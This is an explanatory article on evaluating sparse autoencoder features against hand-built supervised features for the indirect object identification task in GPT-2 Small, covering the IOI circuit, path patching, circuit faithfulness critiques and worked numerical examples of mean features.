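# Indirect Object Identification as a test of sparse autoencoder features in language models

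## Sparse autoencoders, the IOI task and why a known task is needed

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a language model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with the right name, "Mary". GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, does this reliably. Researchers use the task to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a model, trained without labels, that rebuilds a language model's internal state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each vector stands for something a person can name, such as "the indirect object is Mary".

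For most of what a language model does, nobody has a list of the correct vectors to check such a dictionary against. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) proposed checking it on IOI, because *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had already mapped the parts of GPT-2 Small that do the task.

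### Inside the language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. At each position, the model keeps a vector that starts as an encoding of the token there, and each layer in turn adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model computes the logits for the next token from the final sum at the last position.

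Attention heads move information from one position to another. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. A head computes a query vector at the receiving position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. How well the query matches each key determines how much weight that key's position gets. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the receiving position. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head copies from, and the values and output matrix determine what it copies. For example, a head at the final word "to" can attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the position where the model makes its prediction.

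These intermediate vectors are activations, and a researcher can read or overwrite any of them during a run. The individual numbers in them are mostly hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that one neuron (one coordinate of an activation) in a small one-layer model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a network representing more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

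If that is right, an activation is roughly a sum of a few meaningful directions from a very large set. This is a fairly strong hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation $a$, the encoder computes a list of strengths $f$, one for each latent (a latent is one learned unit of the SAE):

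$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent is either off or on with some positive strength. The decoder then adds up the vectors of the latents that are on:

$$\hat a = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the decoder vector of latent $j$, the direction in activation space that the latent stands for, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset. The autoencoder usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

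Training searches for weights that make the following loss small over a large collection of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The squared error term favours accurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the strengths, favours using little of the dictionary, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the squared error. Researchers would like to penalise the number of active latents (L0), but that count has no usable gradient, so they use the L1 sum instead. They also fix every decoder vector at length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the vectors to compensate, without making the SAE any sparser.

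This design is the vanilla SAE, in which the L1 penalty alone produces sparsity. The penalty also causes shrinkage, which means it lowers the strengths of latents that should be active. With one latent, a true strength of 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + f$. This is smallest at $f = 1/2$, so the SAE outputs half the correct value even though $f = 1$ would give a perfect reconstruction.

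A vanilla SAE's encoder both selects which latents are active and estimates how strongly. The gated SAEs in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) use separate parts of the encoder for these two jobs and apply the L1 penalty only to selection. They needed about half as many active latents as vanilla SAEs for comparable reconstruction.

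Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty. Their topK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation, sets the rest to zero, and is trained on squared error alone. The researcher chooses the number of active latents in advance instead of tuning $\lambda$ to reach it.

### The IOI task and three ways to measure it

Every IOI prompt names two people and then repeats one of the names. The repeated name is the subject (S), and the other is the indirect object (IO), which is the correct completion. A third attribute, Pos, records which name comes first. If A is the IO name and B is the S name, the pattern is ABB when the IO name comes first and BAB when it comes second. Wang and colleagues write these patterns as ABBA and BABA because they include the answer.

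| Prompt | IO | S | Pos |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to | Mary | John | ABB |
| When Mike and John went to the store, John gave a book to | Mike | John | ABB |
| When Mary and Alex went to the store, Alex gave a book to | Mary | Alex | ABB |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to | Mary | John | BAB |

Each of the lower three prompts differs from the top one in a single attribute, which makes it a counterfactual prompt for that attribute. Researchers generate many such prompts from templates. Makelov and colleagues filled three templates from lists of 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places. They chose names that are one token long so that token positions match across prompts.

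The standard measure of performance is the logit difference, the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the S name. On the top prompt, that is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Wang and colleagues found an average of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, with the IO name ahead in 99.3% of them. On the prompts of Makelov and colleagues, the average is about 3.3, which makes the IO name roughly 27 times as probable as the S name. A positive difference does not guarantee a correct completion, since a third token can score higher than both names. GPT-2 Small ranks IO above S in about 99% of these prompts but completes only about 91% correctly. Researchers use the logit difference anyway because it is more sensitive than accuracy. Disabling one head may lower the gap from 3.3 to 2.8, say, without changing any prediction, which would leave accuracy the same.

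Researchers use activation patching to find out what information an activation carries. They run the model on the Mike prompt and save, for example, the output of one head at the final "to". Then they run the Mary prompt, replace that head's output with the saved vector, and let the rest of the computation run normally. If the score for "Mike" rises and the score for "Mary" falls, the head's output carried the IO name and later parts of the model used it. Little or no change is harder to interpret, because the name may have been absent from that activation or another head may have supplied it as well.

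Patching from the BAB prompt works a little differently, since the correct answer there is still "Mary". Some activations in GPT-2 Small encode the position of the repeated name, so that later heads avoid attending to it. Patching such an activation from the BAB prompt into the ABB run gives those heads the wrong position, so the logit difference should fall.

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over many prompts, which removes information without inserting a competing value. If the prompts use many different IO names, a head's averaged output no longer singles out "Mary", but it keeps whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Setting the activation to zero is simpler, but it would destroy this shared information too, and zero is an arbitrary value that later layers weren't trained to handle. Wang and colleagues got noisy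 results from zeroing activations.

The effect of mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged. All IOI prompts contain a repeated name, so an average over them preserves the fact of repetition, which is a useful clue. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Makelov and colleagues averaged over IOI prompts, to erase the values of the attributes and little else. Both methods are called mean ablation, but they remove somewhat different information, so the drops in logit difference in the two papers are not directly comparable.

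### Why the usual scores are indirect evidence

An SAE is trained only on a language model's activations, and its loss doesn't depend on what the model does with them. It could in principle learn patterns that are present in the text but play no part in the model's computation. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and tried to rule it out for individual latents. They also looked for a single number for judging a whole dictionary, comparable to test loss in ordinary machine learning, but reported finding nothing satisfactory. They relied instead on manual inspection, counts of how often latents are active, reconstruction loss, and toy models.

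Researchers most often report reconstruction and sparsity scores for SAEs, which are trained directly on both. Gao and colleagues argue that these scores cannot be enough. An SAE with unlimited latents, only one of which may be active at a time, could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. Its reconstructions would be perfect and as sparse as possible, but its dictionary would only list activations, without capturing any structure.

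A more demanding check replaces the activation in the running model with its reconstruction and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Researchers often convert the result into "loss recovered", a scale on which 100% means no damage and 0% means the damage from setting the activation to zero. Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this scale. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2%. By the measure they prefer, the model with the reconstruction inserted predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Even a score without this flaw would apply only to the reconstruction as a whole, which could be excellent even if the individual latents didn't correspond to anything the model uses.

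Automated labelling examines latents one at a time. A language model reads texts on which a latent is active and writes an explanation, which is scored on how well it predicts the latent's activity. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" still scored highly because the scoring gave too little weight to false positives. That flaw can probably be fixed, but a deeper limit is that even an accurate label describes only when a latent is active, not how that activity affects the output.

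Toy models avoid these problems because their builders choose the true features. But a good result on a toy model shows only that SAEs recover the kind of features its builder put in, and it is unclear whether GPT-2 Small has features of that kind.

Gao and colleagues also came closer to a direct check by assembling 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as classifying sentiment, and testing whether any single latent could do each one. They concede that this relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Makelov and colleagues similarly argue that a concept can be meaningful to people even if the model doesn't use it in its computation.

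These scores are still useful because a poor reconstruction shows that the SAE has lost information. But an SAE can score well even if its dictionary contains the wrong vectors.

### The proposal to compare SAEs with features built by hand

Makelov and colleagues pick a task whose workings are already known and use that knowledge to build a second dictionary for it. They label each IOI prompt with its IO, S and Pos values and compute a vector for each value, for example one for IO = Mary. These vectors, called supervised features, can be summed to approximate activations, as an SAE's dictionary vectors can, so both dictionaries can go through the same tests. The first test is whether the reconstructions preserve what the model needs for the task and whether removing them destroys it. The second is whether exchanging a few dictionary features changes IO from Mary to Mike without changing S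 and Pos. The third is whether the latents have readable meanings that fit their role in the computation.

The supervised dictionary is a reference point for judging SAE results. Suppose edits with SAE latents succeed 70% of the time at some place in the model. If supervised edits succeed 95% of the time there, the SAE has missed something that a sum of vectors could have captured. If they also succeed 70% of the time, the problem is probably the choice of attributes or the assumption that sums of directions describe that activation well. Makelov and colleagues call the supervised dictionary a "skyline", but an SAE could do better, because it can vary a latent's strength from prompt to prompt, while a supervised feature always has the same strength.

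An SAE can do well in this comparison without finding the same vectors as the supervised features. It might spread "IO = Mary" over several latents, each active in different sentences, and still allow clean edits. Penalizing it for not matching the supervised features one to one would assume that they are the only correct description.

IOI suited the purpose partly because it is a task in ordinary English, done by a model trained on ordinary text, whereas the tests with the firmest ground truth had used toy models. Wang and colleagues had picked it because it makes linguistic sense and has a simple solution that people can state: find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other. They also identified the heads that do this and the information those heads pass on, so Makelov and colleagues knew what to label and where in the model to look. Few behaviours of language models have been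 studied as closely. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) continues this work in small models built from attention heads alone.

People chose IO, S and Pos, just as people chose sentiment for the classification tasks. Makelov and colleagues accept this as the central limitation of their method. They argue that the three attributes come from experiments on the model's own computation, that other sets of attributes they tried did no better, and that the supervised features have to pass the tests themselves before they serve as a standard for anything else. If Wang and colleagues had misread what the heads compute, the supervised features would repeat the mistake, though a serious one would probably make them fail those tests.

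## The circuit that performs the task, and how well it is established

A circuit is a part of a model's computation that is enough to produce some behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for IOI that uses 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Each class works at one position in the prompt, so the circuit includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Researchers name heads by layer and number, counting both from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

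### One prompt through the circuit

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the circuit works at "went", the second "John" and the final "to".

The previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) attend from "went" to the token before it, "John", and write that token's identity into the residual stream at "went".

At the second "John", two classes of head detect the repetition. The duplicate-token heads (0.1, 3.0 and, less cleanly, 0.10) attend from a token to an earlier copy of it, here the first "John". The induction heads (5.5, 6.9, 5.8 and 5.9) attend to a position whose preceding token matches the current one. Here they attend to "went", because the previous-token heads have marked it as following "John". In other text, induction heads use this match to predict that the same word will follow "John" again. In IOI, their output mainly indicates the position of the first "John",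 though Wang and colleagues did not work out how it does so.

The S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) act at the final "to". They put about half their attention on the second "John" and copy information from there. This information enters the queries of the name movers and lowers their attention to the first "John".

The name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also act at "to". They attend to earlier names in the sentence and copy them to the output. With "John" suppressed, they direct an average of 59% of their attention to the IO name, and the logit of "Mary" rises.

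The S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the outputs of these heads from altered prompts. When the patch came from a prompt with unrelated names in the same places, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it came from a prompt with the first two names swapped, so that the repeated name was right but its position was wrong, the logit difference fell to −0.99 and the model favoured "John". With both pieces of information reversed, it was −3.16. A simple sum fits these results fairly well:

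$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

Here $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the IO name. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference.

The position seems to be relative, because patching from prompts with longer openings but the same distance between the two "John" tokens left the logit difference unchanged. Changing "Mary and John" to "John and Mary" moves the first "John" two tokens further from the second, so the two-valued attribute Pos can represent this distance.

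### Negative and backup name movers

Two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names as the name movers do but lower the logits of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they hedge the model's predictions, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The remaining eight heads are backup name movers. Wang and colleagues found them by mean-ablating all three name movers at once, which they expected to break the task. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Four of the backup heads behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. Wang and colleagues admit that the cutoff for including a head was arbitrary. They suggest that the compensation comes from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network, but they did not test this.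 Because other heads can compensate, the effect of ablating a head is an unreliable measure of how much it normally contributes.

### How they found the circuit

Ordinary activation patching changes everything downstream of a head, so it does not show whether the head affected the output directly or through another head. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these cases. It measures the effect of one head, the sender, on one receiver, such as the query of a later head:

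1. Run the model on the IOI prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save all activations from both runs.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with every head fixed at its saved output, except the sender, whose output comes from the unrelated-names run. Record what the receiver gets.
3. Run the IOI prompt once more, inserting only the recorded value at the receiver and letting everything after it run normally.

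The second step fixes the other heads, so the sender cannot influence the receiver through them. The drop in logit difference in the third step measures how important the direct path is.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. They first found the few heads with a large direct effect on the logits, which were the name movers and negative name movers. They then looked for heads that affected the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. In the same way, they found that the duplicate-token and induction heads affected the S-inhibition heads' values, and that the previous-token heads affected the induction heads' keys.

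They also tested whether name movers copy names. They took the residual stream at a name after the first layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately), passed it through a head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The main duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads also showed their expected attention patterns on sequences of random tokens, so those patterns aren't specific to IOI.

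Another experiment traced the position information to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching these heads with outputs from prompts with a different name position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching them with outputs from prompts with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect, so they supply very little information about the name. The S-inhibition heads could get the name from the residual stream at the second "John", which already contains it.

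The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on repetition to exclude the wrong name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model then ranked S above IO in 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

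### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the circuit as a whole. In each test, they mean-ablate some heads and measure the average logit difference $F$. They write $F(M)$ for its value in the full model $M$, and $F(C)$ for its value when only the heads in the circuit $C$ keep their normal outputs.

A circuit is faithful if its logit difference, $F(C)$, is close to the full model's, $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46 and the full model's logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of it.

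A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough for the task. A researcher who finds one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. The omission becomes visible only after removing that circuit from both sides of the comparison, because the explanation then has nothing left while the model still works. Completeness therefore requires the following score to be small for every set of heads $K$ in the circuit:

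$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

There are too many sets of heads to try them all. The score was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But a greedy search, which built high-scoring sets one head at a time, found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of these sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues could not explain such sets, and they say that the circuit fails this harder test.

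Minimality requires every head to affect the circuit's performance, at least after some other heads are removed. For example, removing three of the four S-inhibition heads leaves the circuit with a logit difference of 0.92, and removing the fourth, 7.9, lowers it to 0.24. Every head passed, but the smallest effects were only about 1% of the original logit difference, and several of the weakest heads were backup name movers.

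Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler, 13-head circuit without the backup name movers, the negative name movers or the less clear-cut duplicate-token and induction heads. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so faithfulness alone would not have favoured the larger circuit. The smaller circuit was less complete when tested on random sets and whole classes of heads, though the greedy search found similarly large failures in both.

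All of these tests leave the MLPs running. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The MLPs therefore contribute something the circuit does not explain.

### Predicted effects of editing each attribute

Makelov and colleagues use the circuit to choose where to test dictionaries and to predict the results. They work with cross-sections, groups of attention-head activations that serve one role in the circuit. They change a whole group at once because single heads have weaker effects. The table gives their predictions for replacing one attribute while keeping the others fixed.

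| Cross-section | Edit IO | Edit S | Edit Pos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of duplicate-token and induction heads, at the second S name | No effect | Lower logit difference | Lower logit difference |
| Values of S-inhibition heads, at the second S name | No effect | Lower logit difference | Lower logit difference |
| Outputs of S-inhibition heads, at "to" | No effect | Lower logit difference | Lower logit difference |
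| Queries and keys of name movers and backup name movers, edited together | Unclear | Little harm | Little harm |
| Outputs of name movers and backup name movers, at "to" | Answer changes to the new name | Little effect | Little effect |

The first three rows concern the information that suppresses the repeated name. Editing it should weaken the suppression, which doesn't depend on the IO name. The last row comes after the name movers have selected a name, so only a change to that name should matter.

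The query at "to" works by matching the keys at the two names, which explains the row for queries and keys. The queries carry S and Pos, but if an edit changes "John" to "Alex" in both the query and the keys, they still match, and the head still avoids the repeated name. Changing only the query should break the match and do more harm. The effect of an IO edit is unclear because Wang and colleagues did not fully describe the role of the IO name in this step, and Makelov and colleagues found that one name mover, 10.0, also lowers its attention to the IO name.

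The predictions for S are weaker than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues found that changing the repeated name made almost no difference at the duplicate-token and induction heads. At the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, substituting an unrelated name lowered the logit difference to 2.45, which still leaves the correct answer well ahead. As a result, Makelov and colleagues found that the model often predicts the same token after a true S edit as it does with no edit, so a poor dictionary can appear to edit S well. Pos is a much better test at these heads because reversing it can reverse the answer.

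### How far later checks support the circuit

The 87% figure depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test while varying one choice at a time. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole head outputs, although they described the circuit as a set of connections between heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with those from a single unrelated-names prompt instead of an average, and when they ablated at every token position. Averaging the percentages of individual prompts also gave a substantially higher result than dividing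 the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's.

Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Such outliers can arise when the full model's logit difference, which is the score's denominator, is close to zero. The spread in the middle half is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

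They argue that the choice of ablation helps define the task, not that the circuit is wrong. To pass under zero ablation, a circuit must also include whatever makes the model output a name, whereas mean ablation tests only how the model chooses between the names. Wang and colleagues meant to answer that narrower question, which is also the one that matters for dictionaries of IO, S and Pos. Still, the 87% figure is the result of one reasonable procedure, not a fixed property of the circuit.

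Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set stricter standards. They test whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to do better on a random prompt, whether the model's performance with the circuit removed is statistically independent of its original performance, and whether every connection in the circuit matters more than randomly added ones. The IOI circuit failed all three tests. Of the six circuits they tested, only the two that programmers had built directly into a model passed all three.

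Some of this was expected, since a circuit that recovers 87% of the logit difference will probably perform worse than the full model on most prompts, and the greedy search had already shown that the circuit was incomplete. The failure on minimality is more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections with little loss of faithfulness, even though every head had passed the earlier minimality test. The results are compatible because Wang and colleagues counted a head as necessary if removing it mattered in at least one weakened version of the circuit, whereas Shi and colleagues removed connections from the intact circuit.

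The IOI circuit does well on looser tests. It is significantly more faithful than random circuits that are 90% of the size of the whole model. Removing it also does more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. The second result calls for some caution, because under the ablation method Shi and colleagues used, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. They attribute this to artifacts of the data. They conclude that circuits like this one fall short of the ideal but are "far from being random subnetworks".

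The list of heads could be right even if the account of what they do is wrong. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests that account on two kinds of changed prompt that the circuit should not be able to solve if it follows the published algorithm. The circuit solved them anyway, and its logit difference stayed high while the full model's performance dropped. Most of its heads behaved almost exactly as they do on normal IOI prompts. So the heads are more general than the description "find the repeated name and exclude it", which must be incomplete. The drop in the full model's performance also means that parts outside the circuit affect the answer on these prompts. Tests of dictionaries on standard IOI prompts avoid most of this problem, but they rely on a description that may be accurate only for those prompts.

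### Whether another circuit would do as well

It is also uncertain whether there is a single correct circuit to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough that every competing explanation could be listed. The networks computed Boolean functions, which combine true and false inputs. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour without error, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could fit the same network.

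Later work points to similar problems in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that circuits are also not unique in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, which suggests that they are not just different descriptions of one mechanism, any of which could serve as the reference.

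*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained models answering natural-language questions. Alternative groups that were enough to produce the answer were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident. It is hard to say which case IOI resembles, because GPT-2 Small almost always ranks IO above S but gives the IO name an average probability of only 49%.

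For IOI, the 13-head circuit shows that quite different sets of heads can score well on faithfulness. This would be a serious problem for a test that scored an SAE by how well it reproduced the circuit. Makelov and colleagues instead judge an edit by whether the model then predicts the same token as when they patch in the true activation from the counterfactual prompt. If a cross-section includes a useless head or misses a useful one, the same limitation applies to both the edit and the true activation. Errors in the circuit therefore don't by themselves make a bad edit look good, though they can make a cross-section a poor place to run the test.

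The most important predictions also rest on evidence that does not depend on the circuit being complete or unique. Patching the S-inhibition outputs directly showed that they carry the position and name of S, and the copying test showed that name movers write the name they attend to. The evidence is weaker for other predictions, such as those about S at the earliest heads and IO in the name movers' queries and keys. A surprising result there could mean that the prediction was wrong rather than that the dictionary was flawed.

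None of this shows whether dictionary features are unique. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves open whether circuits built from SAE latents have as many alternatives as circuits built from attention heads.

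## Supervised features as the standard of comparison

Makelov and colleagues build their supervised dictionary on the assumption that each activation in the circuit is roughly a sum of separate contributions from IO, S and Pos. For a prompt $p$ with Mary as IO, John as S and the order ABB, the approximation is

$$a(p) \approx \hat a(p) = \bar a + u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{S}=\text{John}} + u_{\text{Pos}=\text{ABB}}$$

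Here $a(p)$ is the activation at one place in the model, such as the output of one head at "to", and $\bar a$ is its average over all IOI prompts. The average holds whatever the prompts have in common and corresponds to the constant offset in an SAE. The other three vectors are supervised features, and each one is the difference between two averages:

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}\big[a(p) \mid \text{IO}(p)=\text{Mary}\big] - \bar a$$

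The first term averages only over prompts in which Mary is the IO name. Those prompts contain many S names and both orders, in almost the same proportions as the whole dataset, so the contributions of S and Pos nearly cancel in the subtraction, leaving the difference between Mary prompts and the average prompt. The proportions differ slightly because Mary cannot be both IO and S in one prompt. With 216 equally common names, the resulting error is only 1/215 of the vector for S = Mary.

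Makelov and colleagues call these mean features. They compute a separate set for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads in the circuit, at the token positions where each head operates. A name has one vector as IO and another as S, because the model may process "Mary" differently in the two roles.

Makelov and colleagues argue that supervised features for IOI can have a fixed strength because a name is either in the sentence or not, and either repeated or not. A fixed strength would be a poor assumption for a property that varies by degree, such as how favourable a review is.

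### A worked example

Suppose the activations at some place in the model have only two coordinates, and the dataset has two IO names, two S names and both orders of the names. The table gives invented activations for the eight possible prompts.

| IO | S | ABB | BAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | John | (9, 5) | (9, 1) |
| Mary | Alex | (5, 7) | (5, 3) |
| Mike | John | (3, 3) | (3, −1) |
| Mike | Alex | (3, 5) | (3, 1) |

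The average of all eight is (5, 3). The four Mary prompts average (7, 4), so the vector for IO = Mary is (7, 4) − (5, 3) = (2, 1). The four Mike prompts average (3, 2), which gives (−2, −1) for IO = Mike. The same calculation gives (1, −1) for S = John and (0, 2) for Pos = ABB. The reconstruction of the first activation in the table is therefore

$$(5,3) + (2,1) + (1,-1) + (0,2) = (8,5)$$

The true activation is (9, 5), so the reconstruction misses it by (1, 0).

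To change the IO name from Mary to Mike, the researcher subtracts the Mary vector from the true activation and adds the Mike vector:

$$(9,5) - (2,1) + (-2,-1) = (5,3)$$

The activation on the real Mike prompt with John and ABB is (3, 3). The edit gets the second coordinate right but makes only two thirds of the necessary change in the first, because IO and S interact in this example. Replacing Mary with Mike lowers the first coordinate by 6 when S is John and by 2 when S is Alex, and the supervised features can represent only the average, 4.

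The edit starts from the true activation rather than the reconstruction, so it keeps whatever the three features leave out. This is useful if the leftover part holds unrelated information, such as which object John gave. Here it causes an error, because the leftover (1, 0) is right for Mary but wrong for Mike. Whether this error matters depends on how later parts of the model use the first coordinate, which is a reason to compare the tokens the model predicts after the edit and after the true patch, as well as the activations.

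### The prompts behind the averages

In the first template, two people argue and one then says something to the other. In the second, they have fun somewhere and one gives the other an object. In the third, they work somewhere and one decides to give the other an object. Makelov and colleagues used the first two templates for training and the third for testing, and split the names, objects and places evenly between the two sets. The accuracy of about 91% and mean logit difference of about 3.3 come from the test set. Wang and colleagues had used more templates, but using fewer made it easier to keep the names at matching token positions. Makelov and colleagues say their results also hold when the positions shift.

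The supervised features were computed from 20,000 prompts and validated on another 5,000. If all 216 names are equally common, each is the IO in about 93 of the 20,000 prompts, while each Pos vector is averaged over about 10,000, so the name vectors are noisier. The validation prompts must use the same names as the 20,000, even though the test set has names of its own, because a name missing from the averages has no vector. The supervised features can therefore generalise to new combinations of known names but not to new names.

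### When to use least squares instead

Mean features work in IOI because the researchers generated the prompts and could make the three attributes almost independent. Ordinary text offers no such guarantee. Take the vectors from the worked example, without the interaction, and suppose that three quarters of the Mary prompts have the order ABB, compared with only one quarter of the Mike prompts. The average over Mary prompts now includes more of the ABB vector than of the BAB vector, and the mean feature for Mary becomes

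$$(2,1) + \tfrac34(0,2) + \tfrac14(0,-2) = (2,2)$$

The feature for Mike becomes (−2, −2) in the same way. Swapping the two features now changes the activation by (−4, −4) instead of (−4, −2). The extra (0, −2) is half of the change from ABB to BAB, so an edit meant to change only the name also partly changes the order.

For correlated attributes, Makelov and colleagues recommend choosing all the vectors together, to minimise the squared error over the $N$ prompts:

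$$\min_{u}\ \frac1N \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big\lVert a(p_k) - \bar a - u_{\text{IO}(p_k)} - u_{\text{S}(p_k)} - u_{\text{Pos}(p_k)} \big\rVert_2^2$$

This is the SAE's reconstruction loss without the sparsity penalty, which is unnecessary because every prompt has exactly three active features. It is also a linear regression with a yes-or-no input for each value of each attribute, so it can be solved directly, without gradual training. In that solution, the vector for Mary is the average, over Mary prompts, of what remains after subtracting $\bar a$ and each prompt's S and Pos vectors. The subtraction removes the effect of the excess ABB prompts, and the Mary vector in the example returns to (2, 1).

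An advantage of mean features is that the vector for Mary does not depend on which other attributes the researcher has labelled. But if the researcher labelled both "the IO name" and "the correct answer", which are always the same, the reconstruction would include the Mary vector twice. Least squares would instead divide the contribution between the two labels.

### Attributes with no linear trace

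Mean features work well even when a researcher does not know in advance which attributes an activation represents, because the vectors for an attribute with no linear representation shrink to zero as the number of prompts grows. Makelov and colleagues derive this from a theorem by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues in *LEACE* (2023) about logistic regression, a standard classifier that predicts an attribute from weighted sums of the activation's coordinates. With unlimited data, the best such classifier makes the same prediction for every activation if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the attribute. When the averages are the same, each equals $\bar a$, so subtracting $\bar a$ leaves zero.

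An attribute can be present in the activations without being linearly represented. Suppose one value of the attribute produces the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often, and another produces (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often. Both values average (0, 0), so both mean features are zero, but checking which coordinate is non-zero distinguishes them perfectly. A supervised dictionary misses such information, which remains in the reconstruction error.

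Least squares has a similar property when the attributes are independent. If an attribute has no linear trace, least squares gives all its values the same vector, which may not be zero, so exchanging one value for another has no effect. With a finite dataset, both methods produce some noise instead of exact zeros.

### Whether the supervised features work

The supervised dictionary's reconstructions largely preserved the model's performance on the task. In the first version of their paper (May 2024), Makelov and colleagues report that edits gave the same predicted token as the true counterfactual activation more than 80% of the time at every place they tested, excluding the less informative S edits. *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task*, a follow-up (June 2024), reports that better-tuned SAEs came close to the supervised features in editing.

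An edit that changes IO and leaves S alone is impressive only if the activation encoded both. Many places in the circuit encode S and Pos together, and the queries of one name mover head, 10.0, encode IO, S and Pos. To edit several heads, Makelov and colleagues computed all the edited activations first and then inserted them together. Editing one head after another caused problems with the name movers, because an edit in layer 9 changes the input to the heads in layer 10, and applying the same edit again there may be a mistake.

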